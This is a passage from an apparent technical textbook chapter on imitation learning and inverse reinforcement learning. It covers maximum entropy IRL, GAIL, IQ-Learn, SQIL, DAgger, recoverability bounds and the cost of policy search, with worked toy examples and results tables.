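The gradient is the expert's feature totals minus the learner's. If the expert spends more time in the lane than the learner does, the update raises the lane's weight. The weights stop changing when the totals match. L is concave here, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a poor local maximum.

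For an example, take a three-step version of the toy road, where only the first two steering choices affect the states visited. The expert steers left nine times out of ten in every state. In 100 typical demonstrations, the average totals are 2.80 steps in the lane and 0.01 on the grass. The learner starts with both weights at zero, so all four rollouts are equally likely and its totals are 2 and 0.25. The gradient is

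$$(2.80,\ 0.01) - (2,\ 0.25) = (0.80,\ -0.24)$$

With a step size of 1, these numbers become the new weights. The learner's totals change to 2.41 and 0.08, and the average log-likelihood of a demonstration rises from −1.39 to −0.88.

| Steering | Steps in lane, on grass | Share of demonstrations | Model at start | After one update | After convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 3, 0 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.486 | 0.81 |
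| Left, right | 2, 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.218 | 0.09 |
| Right, left | 2, 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.218 | 0.09 |
| Right, right | 1, 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.077 | 0.01 |

Further updates bring the weights to ln 9, or about 2.2, on the lane and 0 on the grass. This is the original reward, 1 in the lane and 0 elsewhere, multiplied by a number that reflects how reliably the expert steers. Apart from this scaling, the algorithm recovers the reward exactly because this expert happens to fit the model perfectly.

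Listing every rollout is impossible on longer tasks, since choosing between two actions 100 times gives $2^{100}$ possible rollouts. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the end, computing for each state the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all the ways to continue. These sums give the probability of each action. A forward pass then computes how often the learner visits each state, which is all the gradient requires. Both passes need the transition rule.

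Entropy also lets the method handle imperfect demonstrations. The older approach searches for a reward that makes the expert clearly better than every alternative, but often no such reward exists when the expert is a person. The maximum entropy model makes poor rollouts less likely without ruling them out. It also gives equally good routes equal probability. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first street. A model that chooses each turn by the value of the best route beyond it gives the separate route a probability of 1/2 and the two that share a street 1/4 each. The maximum entropy model gives each route 1/3.

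When actions have uncertain outcomes, the probability of a rollout also depends on chance. Ziebart and colleagues multiply $e^{w\cdot\varphi(\xi)}$ by the probabilities of the rollout's transitions, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. This gives too much weight to gambles. Suppose one action leads to a total reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, and another always leads to 3. The approximation weights the gamble by the average of $e^0$ and $e^4$, which is 27.8, and the safe action by $e^3$, which is 20.1. It therefore predicts that the expert gambles 58% of the time, although the gamble's average reward is only 2.

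In 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey published a version called maximum causal entropy, which corrects this. It counts only the randomness of the policy's own choices:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The model averages over the possible next states before it exponentiates, so the gamble gets a weight of $e^2$ and a probability of 27%. This is the noisy-expert model from the discussion of transferable rewards, and later methods mostly use it.

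### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed their method to model how drivers choose routes. They collected 12 weeks of location data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 states, each a stretch of road, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. Each trip had its own destination, so the environments differed slightly, but all the trips shared one set of reward weights. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, the researchers trained the models on 20% of the rest and tested them on 7,403 trips. They gave the models each trip's start and end points.

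| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Turn-by-turn choice | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Cheapest route, using the turn-by-turn model's costs | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The improvements are statistically significant, but the lead over the turn-by-turn models is only one or two percentage points. The methods differ more in the probability they assign to the drivers' actual routes. The average log-probability was −6.85 for maximum entropy and −7.91 for the turn-by-turn model, so a typical route was nearly three times as likely under maximum entropy.

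### A game between a reward and a policy

Feature matching and maximum entropy IRL are both instances of a more general problem. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a zero-sum game between two players:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{f}\ \ J_f(\pi^*) - J_f(\pi)$$

where $J_f$ is the expected total reward under f. The reward player picks the f under which the expert beats the learner by the most, and the policy player changes π to remove that difference. If the true reward is one of the available choices of f, the imitation gap can't exceed the largest difference that the reward player can find. With weighted sums of features and weights of length at most 1, that difference is exactly the distance between the expert's and the learner's feature totals.

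The game may not settle if both players respond only to each other's last move. Suppose an expert uses the left lane in half of the episodes and the right lane in the rest, and the learner starts on the right. The reward player rewards the left lane, so the learner moves there completely. The reward player then rewards the right lane, the learner moves back, and the cycle repeats. To prevent this, one player uses a no-regret algorithm, which takes all earlier rounds into account.

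In the dual version, the reward player is the cautious one:

```
start with any policy π_1
for i = 1 to N:                                      # outer loop
    run π_i and record its rollouts
    use a no-regret algorithm to choose a reward f_i
        that scores the expert above the average of π_1, ..., π_i
    π_(i+1) = best policy for f_i                    # inner loop
return the policy with the lowest validation error
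```

In the primal version, the policy player is the cautious one:

```
start with any reward f_1
for i = 1 to N:                                      # outer loop
    π_i = best policy for the average
        of f_1, ..., f_i                             # inner loop
    run π_i and record its rollouts
    f_(i+1) = reward with the largest gap
        between the expert and π_i
return the policy with the lowest validation error
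```

In both versions, the inner loop solves a full reinforcement learning problem by trial and error, and this takes most of the computation. The "best policy" is usually the one that maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus. Maximum entropy IRL is a dual method, because each gradient step changes the reward weights only slightly and the policy then adapts fully.

The primal version's reward only marks the biggest remaining difference between the expert and the latest policy, so in the lane example it can favour the left in one round and the right in the next. The dual version accumulates evidence from all rounds, which makes its reward a more plausible description of what the expert wants, although it is still subject to the ambiguities that no algorithm can remove.

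### Adversarial imitation

Hand-picked features limit the differences that the reward player can detect. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) let the reward be any function of state and action. A policy's occupancy measure records how often each state–action pair occurs. They proved that running maximum causal entropy IRL and then reinforcement learning on the learned reward is equivalent to searching directly for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The penalty that IRL places on complicated rewards determines what "close" means. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) notes that the equivalence relies on an unrestricted class of rewards, which allows the order of the maximum and minimum to be swapped.

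With no penalty at all, the learner has to match the occupancy measure exactly. That is a poor aim with limited data, because any pair missing from the demonstrations would count as something the expert never does. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that leads to a more forgiving measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their method, called GAIL, trains a discriminator D(s, a), a network that estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner and not from the expert:

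$$\min_\pi\ \max_D\ \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ln D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\ln(1 - D(s,a))\right]$$

The learner receives a reward of −ln D(s, a), which is high for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

The toy road shows how the reward changes during training. Expert A is in the lane and steers left at every step, while learner B does so in about 81% of its steps. The best discriminator therefore assigns this state-action pair a probability of 0.805/(0.805 + 1) = 0.446 of coming from B, and B earns a reward of 0.81 for it. B earns nothing for any pair that A never produces. Once the learner drives exactly like A, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every pair that occurs, so all of these pairs earn the same reward.

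GAIL alternates small updates to the discriminator with small updates to the policy, without fully training either one before updating the other. The policy updates use a method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Swamy and colleagues classify GAIL as a primal method.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Each demonstration contained about 50 state–action pairs, and the scores below are averages (higher is better):

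| Task | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |

GAIL did much better than behaviour cloning on most of the harder tasks, but worse on Reacher, where a robot arm moves to a target. Part of GAIL's lead may come from a weak behaviour cloning baseline. Spencer and colleagues later got behaviour cloning to match the expert on HalfCheetah with 25 demonstrations, although their demonstrations may have been longer.

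GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. On the Humanoid task, it used about 4,000 state–action pairs recorded from the expert and 75 million from its own rollouts. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL needed about as much interaction as training the expert on the true reward. They suggest starting from a policy trained by behavioral cloning to save time.

### Learning a Q-function instead

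Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, remove the separate reward player. In the maximum causal entropy model, a Q-function determines both a policy and a reward:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{\,Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right]$$

where $V(s) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ and λ is the discount factor. For each Q, the best policy for the implied reward is already known, so there is no inner problem to solve. The game becomes a single maximisation over Q, which is concave if Q can be any function.

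The offline version shows how close this is to behaviour cloning. With a penalty on the squared reward, it minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[Q(s,a) - V(s)\right] + c\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - \lambda V(s')\right)^2\right]$$

for some constant c. Since Q − V is ln π, the first term is the ordinary logarithmic loss of behaviour cloning. Information about the dynamics enters only through the second term, which links each action to the state that followed it. Like a cloned policy, the offline version would learn nothing about the shoulder from A's demonstrations. The online version also uses the learner's own rollouts.

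With one demonstration per task, the online version scored 4,363 on Ant, compared with 2,299 for GAIL and 4,700 for the expert. On Humanoid it scored 5,227, compared with 233 for GAIL and 5,313 for the expert. These results are good evidence that the method learns from very little expert data.

In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) object that Garg and colleagues' practical algorithm departs from its theory. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, penalising the reward only on the expert's data makes training unstable. Garg and colleagues therefore also apply the penalty to the learner's data in these tasks. The penalty then depends on the policy, so the simple formula for the best policy no longer holds.

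Al-Hafez and colleagues also criticise how the method treats states that end an episode. Many imitation methods implicitly give such states a reward of zero. If all other rewards are positive, as in GAIL, the learner gains by prolonging the episode even when the expert would not. Their version computes the correct policy update, keeps the rewards within fixed bounds and handles final states separately. *RAPID* (2025) uses this version to train a drone to fly among obstacles using a camera.

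### Fixing the reward in advance

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses a fixed reward instead of learning one. It assigns a reward of 1 to every step in the demonstrations and 0 to every step in the learner's own rollouts. A standard Q-learning algorithm then trains on an equal mix of the two.

This is enough to teach recovery. On the toy road, steering left in the lane gets a reward of 1, which gives the lane a high value. Steering left on the shoulder gets 0 but leads to the lane, so it is better than steering right towards the grass. The learner discovers this from its own rollouts, without a demonstration of how to return. Reddy and colleagues show that SQIL is nearly equivalent to behaviour cloning with a penalty on implied rewards. Offline IQ-Learn also has such a penalty, but SQIL's covers the learner's rollouts as well. In their tests on image-based games and simulated robots,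 SQIL beat behaviour cloning and was competitive with GAIL.

The method's weakness appears when the learner succeeds, because the learner's own steps receive a reward of 0 even when they match the demonstrations. Training on an equal mix of demonstrated and learner steps keeps the average reward for a perfectly copied step at 1/2 or more, and Reddy and colleagues recommend stopping once the training loss reaches its minimum. Garg and colleagues argue that the method can become unstable near the end of training because the reward for a step depends on which dataset it came from. They also found it uncompetitive when given only one demonstration per task.

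The two approaches are more similar than this dispute suggests. Al-Hafez and colleagues proved that IQ-Learn with the penalty on both datasets amounts to Q-learning with fixed rewards, such as 1 for the expert's steps and −1 for the learner's.

### Which rewards can be reused

GAIL and SQIL return a policy but no reward function, so *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't fully count GAIL as IRL. Sun and van der Schaar also list GAIL under imitation learning, and give AIRL, a related adversarial method from 2017, as an example of a method that learns a reward model. AIRL can restrict the reward to depend only on the state, which is meant to make it transfer to new dynamics.

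Maximum entropy IRL returns feature weights, which a designer can inspect and apply elsewhere. The feature-matching algorithm also returns weights, but Abbeel and Ng prove guarantees only for the performance of its policies.

IQ-Learn falls in between. On Hopper, its implied rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, which is strong evidence that they are informative in the training environment. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards depend on the dynamics and can't simply be moved to a new environment. Swamy and colleagues add that a Q-function has to encode the dynamics during training, and the algorithm then has to subtract them to get the reward, which wastes data and can introduce errors. They also doubt that such methods would infer a consistent reward from demonstrations recorded under different dynamics.

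## What a learner gains by seeing its own mistakes

The two learners in the loop example look the same on the expert's demonstrations, but anyone watching them run would soon notice which one fails to come back. Online imitation methods use this information. The best known is DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the expert labels the states the learner reached with the actions the learner should have taken.

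### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger in 2011 as a repeated form of behaviour cloning:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner's current policy runs in the environment, and the system records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. The learner adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and retrains on the whole set.
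5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Suppose training on A's demonstrations on the toy road produces learner B, which chooses its action by coin toss whenever it is off the lane. When B drives, about one in ten of the states it visits is on the shoulder or the grass. A labels all of these off-lane states "left", so the next policy has examples of how to return to the lane, which A's own driving never provided.

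The expert can also take control at random for part of each rollout, less often with each round. Early policies are poor, and the expert's help keeps them from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach.

Ross and colleagues treat each round as a round of online learning, in which the options are policies. The loss of a policy in round i is its disagreement with the expert on the states that the current policy $\pi_i$ visits:

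$$\ell_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right]$$

Retraining on all the data picks the policy with the lowest total loss over the rounds so far. This rule is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at some minimum rate. Let ε be the lowest average loss that any single policy achieves over all N rounds. By the definition of regret,

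$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) = \varepsilon + \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(N)}{N}$$

The left side averages each policy's error on its own states, and at least one policy does no worse than the average. DAgger therefore finds a policy whose error on the states it visits is close to ε. Its imitation gap is at most about μεT, plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to μT. The loss is generally not strongly convex for neural networks, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

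The guarantee is also only as good as ε, which depends on the states that DAgger's own policies happened to visit. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) constructs a case where this dependence causes a problem. A walker makes three choices on a branching path and has only two policies, "always left" and "always right". The expert goes left at the first fork, then keeps left on the left side of the tree and right on the right side. Choosing left at the first fork leads to the right side a quarter of the time. "Always left" is the better policy because its choices differ from the expert's 0.5 times per walk on average, compared with once for "always right". Behaviour cloning picks "always left" if it has enough demonstrations.

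Suppose DAgger starts from a single demonstration in which the expert slips. Two of the demonstration's three labels are "right", so the learner always goes right. Every later rollout adds one "left" label and two more "right" labels, so the learner never switches. Its regret is zero because "always right" is the better option on the states it visited. As in the click example, regret doesn't count the better data that another choice would have produced. More starting demonstrations make such a bad start much less likely, and a policy class that contains the expert's policy removes the problem.

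### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and the learner steered from game images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The cloned policy kept falling off however many laps the person drove, because the laps were nearly alike and contained little about recovery. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. The theory would require something like a thousand rounds for a lap of that length, far more than DAgger needed in this test.

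In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before an obstacle. A Mario trained only to copy the expert therefore had no example to follow when it ended up pressed against an obstacle. It often stayed stuck, and more demonstrations didn't help. After 20 rounds, DAgger's Mario travelled 2,980 units on average, on stages 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The average was 3,030 when the expert also took some of the actions, starting with a larger share and halving it each round.

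The third test was reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A model that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained with the model's own guess for that letter as the input, reached 85.5%. The gain is small, probably because the previous guess is only a small part of the model's input.

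All of these learners were linear models, probably too simple to copy their experts exactly. DAgger's advantage should be greatest in that case. Laskey and colleagues tested this on 100 random grid worlds with a simulated expert. DAgger clearly beat behaviour cloning when the policies were linear, but the two methods improved at the same rate with deep decision trees, which could represent the expert's policy.

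### The performance difference lemma

Low error on the learner's own states is useful because of an identity that Swamy credits to Sham Kakade and John Langford (2002). For any two policies π and π′ in the same environment,

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(Q^{\pi'}_t(s_t,a_t) - V^{\pi'}_t(s_t)\right)\right]$$

To compare two policies, π and π′, we can run π and score each action by how much better or worse it is than following π′, assuming π′ takes over from the next step. On average, the scores from a run add up to the difference in expected total reward between the two policies.

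For the proof, set $V^{\pi'}_{T+1}$ to zero. Along any rollout, the differences $V^{\pi'}_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi'}_t(s_t)$ add up to $-V^{\pi'}_1(s_1)$, because everything in between cancels. Both policies start from the same distribution of states, so J(π′) is the average of $V^{\pi'}_1(s_1)$, and therefore

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r(s_t,a_t) + V^{\pi'}_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi'}_t(s_t)\right)\right]$$

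Given the state and action at step t, the first two terms in the sum average to $Q^{\pi'}_t(s_t,a_t)$, which completes the proof.

Running the learner and scoring it with the expert's values gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V^{\pi^*}_t(s_t) - Q^{\pi^*}_t(s_t,a_t)\right)\right]$$

For a deterministic expert, each term is zero when the learner agrees with the expert and at most μ otherwise. If the learner disagrees in a fraction ε of the states it visits, the sum is at most μεT, the bound DAgger relies on.

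On the toy road with T = 4, B loses only 1 point each time it steers right in the lane before the last step, because A would immediately steer back. Steering right on the shoulder loses 2 points at step 2 and 1 at step 3. Mistakes on the grass come too late to lose any points. Weighted by how often B makes them, the lane mistakes come to 0.276 and the shoulder mistakes to 0.145, which add up to the imitation gap of 0.421.

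The lemma also works the other way round. We can run the expert and score it with the learner's values:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(Q^{\hat\pi}_t(s_t,a_t) - V^{\hat\pi}_t(s_t)\right)\right]$$

The states here come from the expert, so recordings of the expert are enough to sample them. The hard part is now $Q^{\hat\pi}$, which depends on how the learner would behave after leaving those states.

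### Three ways to match an expert

A learner can't compute any of these expressions without the true reward, which it isn't given. Swamy and colleagues replace the unknown function with one that a critic picks from a class of candidates to make the learner look as bad as possible. This gives three objectives.

The learner can match the expert's rewards on its own rollouts, as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does. It can instead match Q-values on the expert's recorded trajectories, which follows from the version of the performance difference lemma that averages over those trajectories. Behaviour cloning is an example of this approach. The learner can also match the expert's Q-values on its own rollouts, roughly as DAgger does.

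In each case, let ε be the average mismatch per step that the critic can find, as a share of the largest mismatch a single step allows. A reward is at most 1, a Q-value can be as large as T, and with the expert's Q-values one action can lose at most μ. Multiplying by the T steps gives the bounds, leaving out constant factors:

| What the learner matches | Practises in the environment | Questions the expert | Largest mismatch in one step | Bound on the imitation gap |
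|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, on its own rollouts | Yes | No | 1 | εT |
| Q-values, on recordings | No | No | T | εT² |
| Expert's Q-values, on its own rollouts | Yes | Yes | μ | εμT |

Swamy and colleagues also proved that some problems reach the εT² bound for Q-value matching on recordings. Therefore, no offline method of this form, including any improved version of behaviour cloning, can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case.

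A learner can't tell from rollouts alone which mistakes matter. Wang and colleagues compare two learners that leave the expert's path equally often and never return, but one ends up in another lane and the other crashes. To prefer the first outcome, a learner needs some information about the possible rewards. A designer can supply this as a list of criteria, such as distance to the nearest car and distance from the edge of the road. The designer doesn't have to know how much each criterion counts, because the learner tries to do well under every reward in the resulting class.

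Reward matching appears to have the best bound without needing an expert available to answer queries. However, it makes the search for a good policy much harder, and in the worst case that search grows exponentially with T.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The exact definition of recoverability takes the worst case over everything the learner might face. Write $Q^{\pi^*}_{f,t}$ and $V^{\pi^*}_{f,t}$ for the expert's values when the reward function is f. Then

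$$\mu = \max_{f,\,t,\,s,\,a}\ \left|\,Q^{\pi^*}_{f,t}(s,a) - V^{\pi^*}_{f,t}(s)\,\right|$$

where f ranges over all candidate rewards and s over all states, including those the expert never visits. So μ depends on the expert, the environment and the candidate rewards together. Ross and colleagues' earlier version considered only the true reward and the states that the learner reaches. The name μ-recoverability appears in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022).

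For the rewards used earlier, μ is 1 in the loop and T on the cliff. It is small if the expert soon gets back to where it would have been without the mistake. Spencer and colleagues describe recoverability as a limit on the "branchiness" of an environment, or how sharply it divides into high-reward and low-reward paths that don't rejoin.

On the cliff, the bound for DAgger is εT², no better than for behaviour cloning. The bound for reward matching doesn't contain μ at all, which seems to mean that IRL avoids the problem. It doesn't, because ε is a different quantity in the two bounds. Take the earlier learner that steps over the edge 10% of the time at the first of 100 steps, so that its average action error is 0.001. Its rewards differ by 0.1 per step, because a learner that falls goes on losing points until the end. Both bounds then give the same loss:

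$$0.001\times 100^2 = 10, \qquad 0.1\times 100 = 10$$

To reduce the reward mismatch to 0.001, this learner would have to go over the edge on the first step with a probability of only 0.001. That is an average action error of 0.00001, or ε/T. If training can't make the policy that accurate, letting the learner see its own falls doesn't help, because no action at the bottom can bring it back.

Rollouts help in the loop because they distinguish between two learners with equal action errors on the demonstrations. The learner that returns immediately has a reward mismatch of about 0.001 per step, while the one that stays away has a mismatch of about 0.047, so reward matching would select the first.

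### Who has to be able to recover

The definition of μ depends on whether the expert could recover from a mistake, but the learner is the one making the mistakes. Swamy's thesis gives a more careful condition under which IRL can avoid compounding errors. Let $\mu_\rho(s)$ be the most that one action in state s can change the total reward, under any candidate reward, if a policy ρ acts from then on. If ρ is the expert, the condition is simply that some policy in the learner's class departs from the expert only where the expert could recover.

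Requiring that the expert be able to recover from the learner's mistakes can be much too strict. An expert who never leaves the lane may not know how to return to it, but that needn't matter if the learner does. Swamy also considers whether the learner could recover from mistakes made in the expert's states, but a learner with a limited policy class may do badly in those states and still do well in the ones it actually reaches.

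The tighter condition allows ρ to be any policy, whether or not the learner could represent it:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_f\left[J_f(\pi^*) - J_f(\pi)\right]\ \le\ \min_{\pi,\,\rho}\left\{\max_f\left[J_f(\pi^*) - J_f(\rho)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_\rho(s_t)\,\left\|\rho(\cdot\mid s_t)-\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\right\|_1\right]\right\}$$

The left side is the largest gap that can remain after IRL has solved its game perfectly. On the right, the first term is how far ρ falls short of the expert. The second term adds up the learner's departures from ρ, each weighted by how much it could matter if ρ took over. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. The proof adds and subtracts $J_f(\rho)$, then applies the performance difference lemma to ρ and π.

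Suppose an expert on the toy road stays in the lane but would steer right forever if it reached the shoulder. In the lane, learner C steers right one time in ten, and it always steers back from the shoulder. The only candidate reward gives 1 point for each step in the lane, so C loses about 9 points over 100 steps. The condition based on the expert gives a bound of roughly 1,800, though the most C could lose is 100. If ρ is instead "always steer left", it drives exactly like the expert from the starting point, so the first term is zero. It could also recover from each of C's mistakes with the loss of one point, so the bound falls to about 18.

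If we set ρ equal to π, the inequality becomes exact, but it then only means that IRL does well when the class contains a good policy. The condition is more informative when ρ is a good policy outside the class and some policy inside the class resembles it. The condition is hard to check because $\mu_\rho$ depends on how the environment responds to mistakes that the demonstrations may not contain. No policy ρ can climb back up the cliff, so the learner still has to avoid the edge almost perfectly.

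### Flying into the tree

Correct labels in the right states can still produce a bad policy. Swamy and colleagues simulated an operator teaching a drone to fly through a forest. The operator dodges trees sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. A cloned policy that minimises squared error learns the average of these actions, which is to fly straight ahead into the tree. DAgger collected extra labels in states the drone itself reached, but it averaged them too and hit the first tree it met.

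Their alternative, DAeQuIL, also queries the expert about the learner's states but replaces squared error with a critic that detects differences in quantities the designer has chosen. In the forest, these quantities were a warning of an imminent crash and the size of the heading change, regardless of direction. The operator always turned sharply when the warning was on, so the drone learned to do the same and got much further into the forest.

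The experiment used one forest layout and a designer who knew which quantities mattered, so it mainly illustrates how averaging fails. In a second test, a rocket-landing game, behaviour cloning alone nearly matched the expert, and DAeQuIL did about as well as DAgger. A policy that can represent several distinct actions in the same state could also avoid the averaging, and it wouldn't need a designer to choose the right quantities.

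### What labels cost people

The planner in Super Mario Bros. could label thousands of states consistently. People find this harder because they get tired and change their minds. Spencer and colleagues point out that a person correcting a robot as it moves must also respond quickly, while their commands have no effect on what happens next.

Laskey and colleagues compared learning from demonstrations alone with DAgger by having ten Berkeley students teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then 40 more for the demonstration-only policy. For the DAgger policy, the robot instead made 40 attempts, and the student watched each one at half speed and used a mouse to mark what the robot should have done. The demonstration-only policies succeeded about 60% of the time, and the DAgger policies about 40%. Each session took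 two hours on average.

This seems to be partly because people's corrections didn't match their own driving. When five of the students drove the arm again and then tried to reproduce their commands with the mouse, the correlation between the two was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm. The DAgger policies also had larger errors on held-out demonstrations, perhaps because the robot's failed attempts led to states that called for complicated recoveries. The study was a small pilot with only two rounds of corrections, but it is good evidence that one can't assume human labels are as reliable as a program's.

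Newer systems are designed to need less human help and to make that help more natural to give. In *VR-DAgger* (Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot hand practises without supervision on three tasks, such as opening a drawer. After a failure, the system finds the part of the attempt where the policy was least certain. It estimates uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. A person in a virtual-reality headset then watches a short clip of that part and takes over the hand to demonstrate what to do. Success rates were up to 23 percentage points higher than with behaviour cloning, and each correction took about 40% less time than when people reviewed whole attempts. Because the person controls the hand and sees the result, this method probably also avoids some of the errors that Laskey and colleagues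 found.

Whether corrections are worth the effort also depends on the unit in which effort is counted. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that if effort is counted per labelled state, a variant of DAgger that collects a label for one state per round can beat behaviour cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. On simulated robots, this variant and a version that started from demonstrations both consistently beat behaviour cloning when a correction took only modestly more effort than a state in a demonstration. Swamy considers the individual label the natural unit when a person corrects a robot. The Berkeley students had to work out each correction from a slowed-down video, so a label probably took them much more effort than a moment of driving with the controller.

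## The cost of searching for a good policy in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs nothing from the expert beyond the demonstrations, but the learner has to practise a great deal. Most of this practice happens in the inner loop, where the learner has to search again for a good policy each time the outer loop changes the reward. Swamy and colleagues find this counter-intuitive, because copying an expert ought to be easier than working out a good policy from a reward alone, yet IRL has to solve the harder problem repeatedly.

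### A tree with a billion leaves

A tree-shaped environment shows how hard a single search can be. At each of T steps the learner picks one of |A| branches, so an episode ends at one of $|A|^T$ leaves. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. The learner sees the reward of any leaf it reaches but doesn't know in advance which leaf has reward 1.

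One rollout visits one leaf. If the reward there is 0, the learner has ruled out only that leaf, because nothing along the path indicates where the reward is. If the rewarded leaf is equally likely to be any of them, k rollouts find it with probability at most $k/|A|^T$, so an even chance of success requires at least $|A|^T/2$ rollouts. Accepting an approximate solution doesn't avoid this search, because a policy that earns half of the best possible reward must end at the rewarded leaf in half of its rollouts, and the learner can't arrange that without finding the leaf. In the worst case, the search therefore needs on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions, where an interaction is one step in the environment. Swamy and colleagues prove this for both the primal and dual versions of IRL, adapting a construction that Sham Kakade published in 2003.

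With two actions at each of thirty steps, the tree has $2^{30}$ = 1,073,741,824 leaves. A car that makes 20 decisions a second, like Kieto's, would finish each rollout in 1.5 seconds and need about 25 years to try half of the leaves. Swamy uses the same tree for robots and language models, where each branch is a motor command or a token.

The bound applies to algorithms that ignore the demonstrations while they search, so it doesn't show that imitation is hard. In this tree, one demonstration reveals the leftmost path, and behaviour cloning would follow it. The search can also be easy when the learner already knows the transition rule. Ziebart and colleagues had a road map of Pittsburgh, so they could compare taxi routes without driving any of them.

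The target of the search can also change during training. The reward player only needs a reward under which the expert beats the learner, even if some other policy beats the expert. Suppose the reward is 1 at the expert's leaf and 2 at some other leaf. Once the learner finds the 2, the reward player moves it to a different leaf, which puts the expert ahead again, and the learner has to restart its search. Methods such as GAIL, which update the policy in small steps, have the same problem. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tracked one such method over its first 100,000 interactions and found that the reward player kept reopening the gap between the expert and the learner as the learner improved.

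### Starting from the expert's states

An expert reset starts a training rollout from a state in one of the demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea. MMDP (moment matching by dynamic programming) learns a separate policy for each step, beginning with the last step and working backwards. For step t, the procedure is:

1. Put the learner in a state that the expert reached at step t.
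2. Take a random action, then follow the policies already learned for steps t + 1 to T.
3. Repeat this many times and record the rollouts.
4. Choose the step-t policy whose future reward comes closest to the expert's, under whichever candidate reward makes the policy look worst.

Suppose the reward in the thirty-step tree is at the expert's leaf. MMDP starts one choice above that leaf, tries both branches and finds the reward on the left. It then moves up one step, tries both branches there, and follows the policy it has just learned for the remaining steps. Reaching the top takes 60 rollouts, most of them shorter than thirty steps, and 930 interactions in total. If the current reward is at another leaf, MMDP may never find it, but this does no harm because the learner only has to match the expert, who also earns nothing under that reward.

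Real environments involve chance, so the learner has to average over many rollouts. Swamy and colleagues prove that each step of MMDP needs at most about

$$\frac{T^3\,|A|^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

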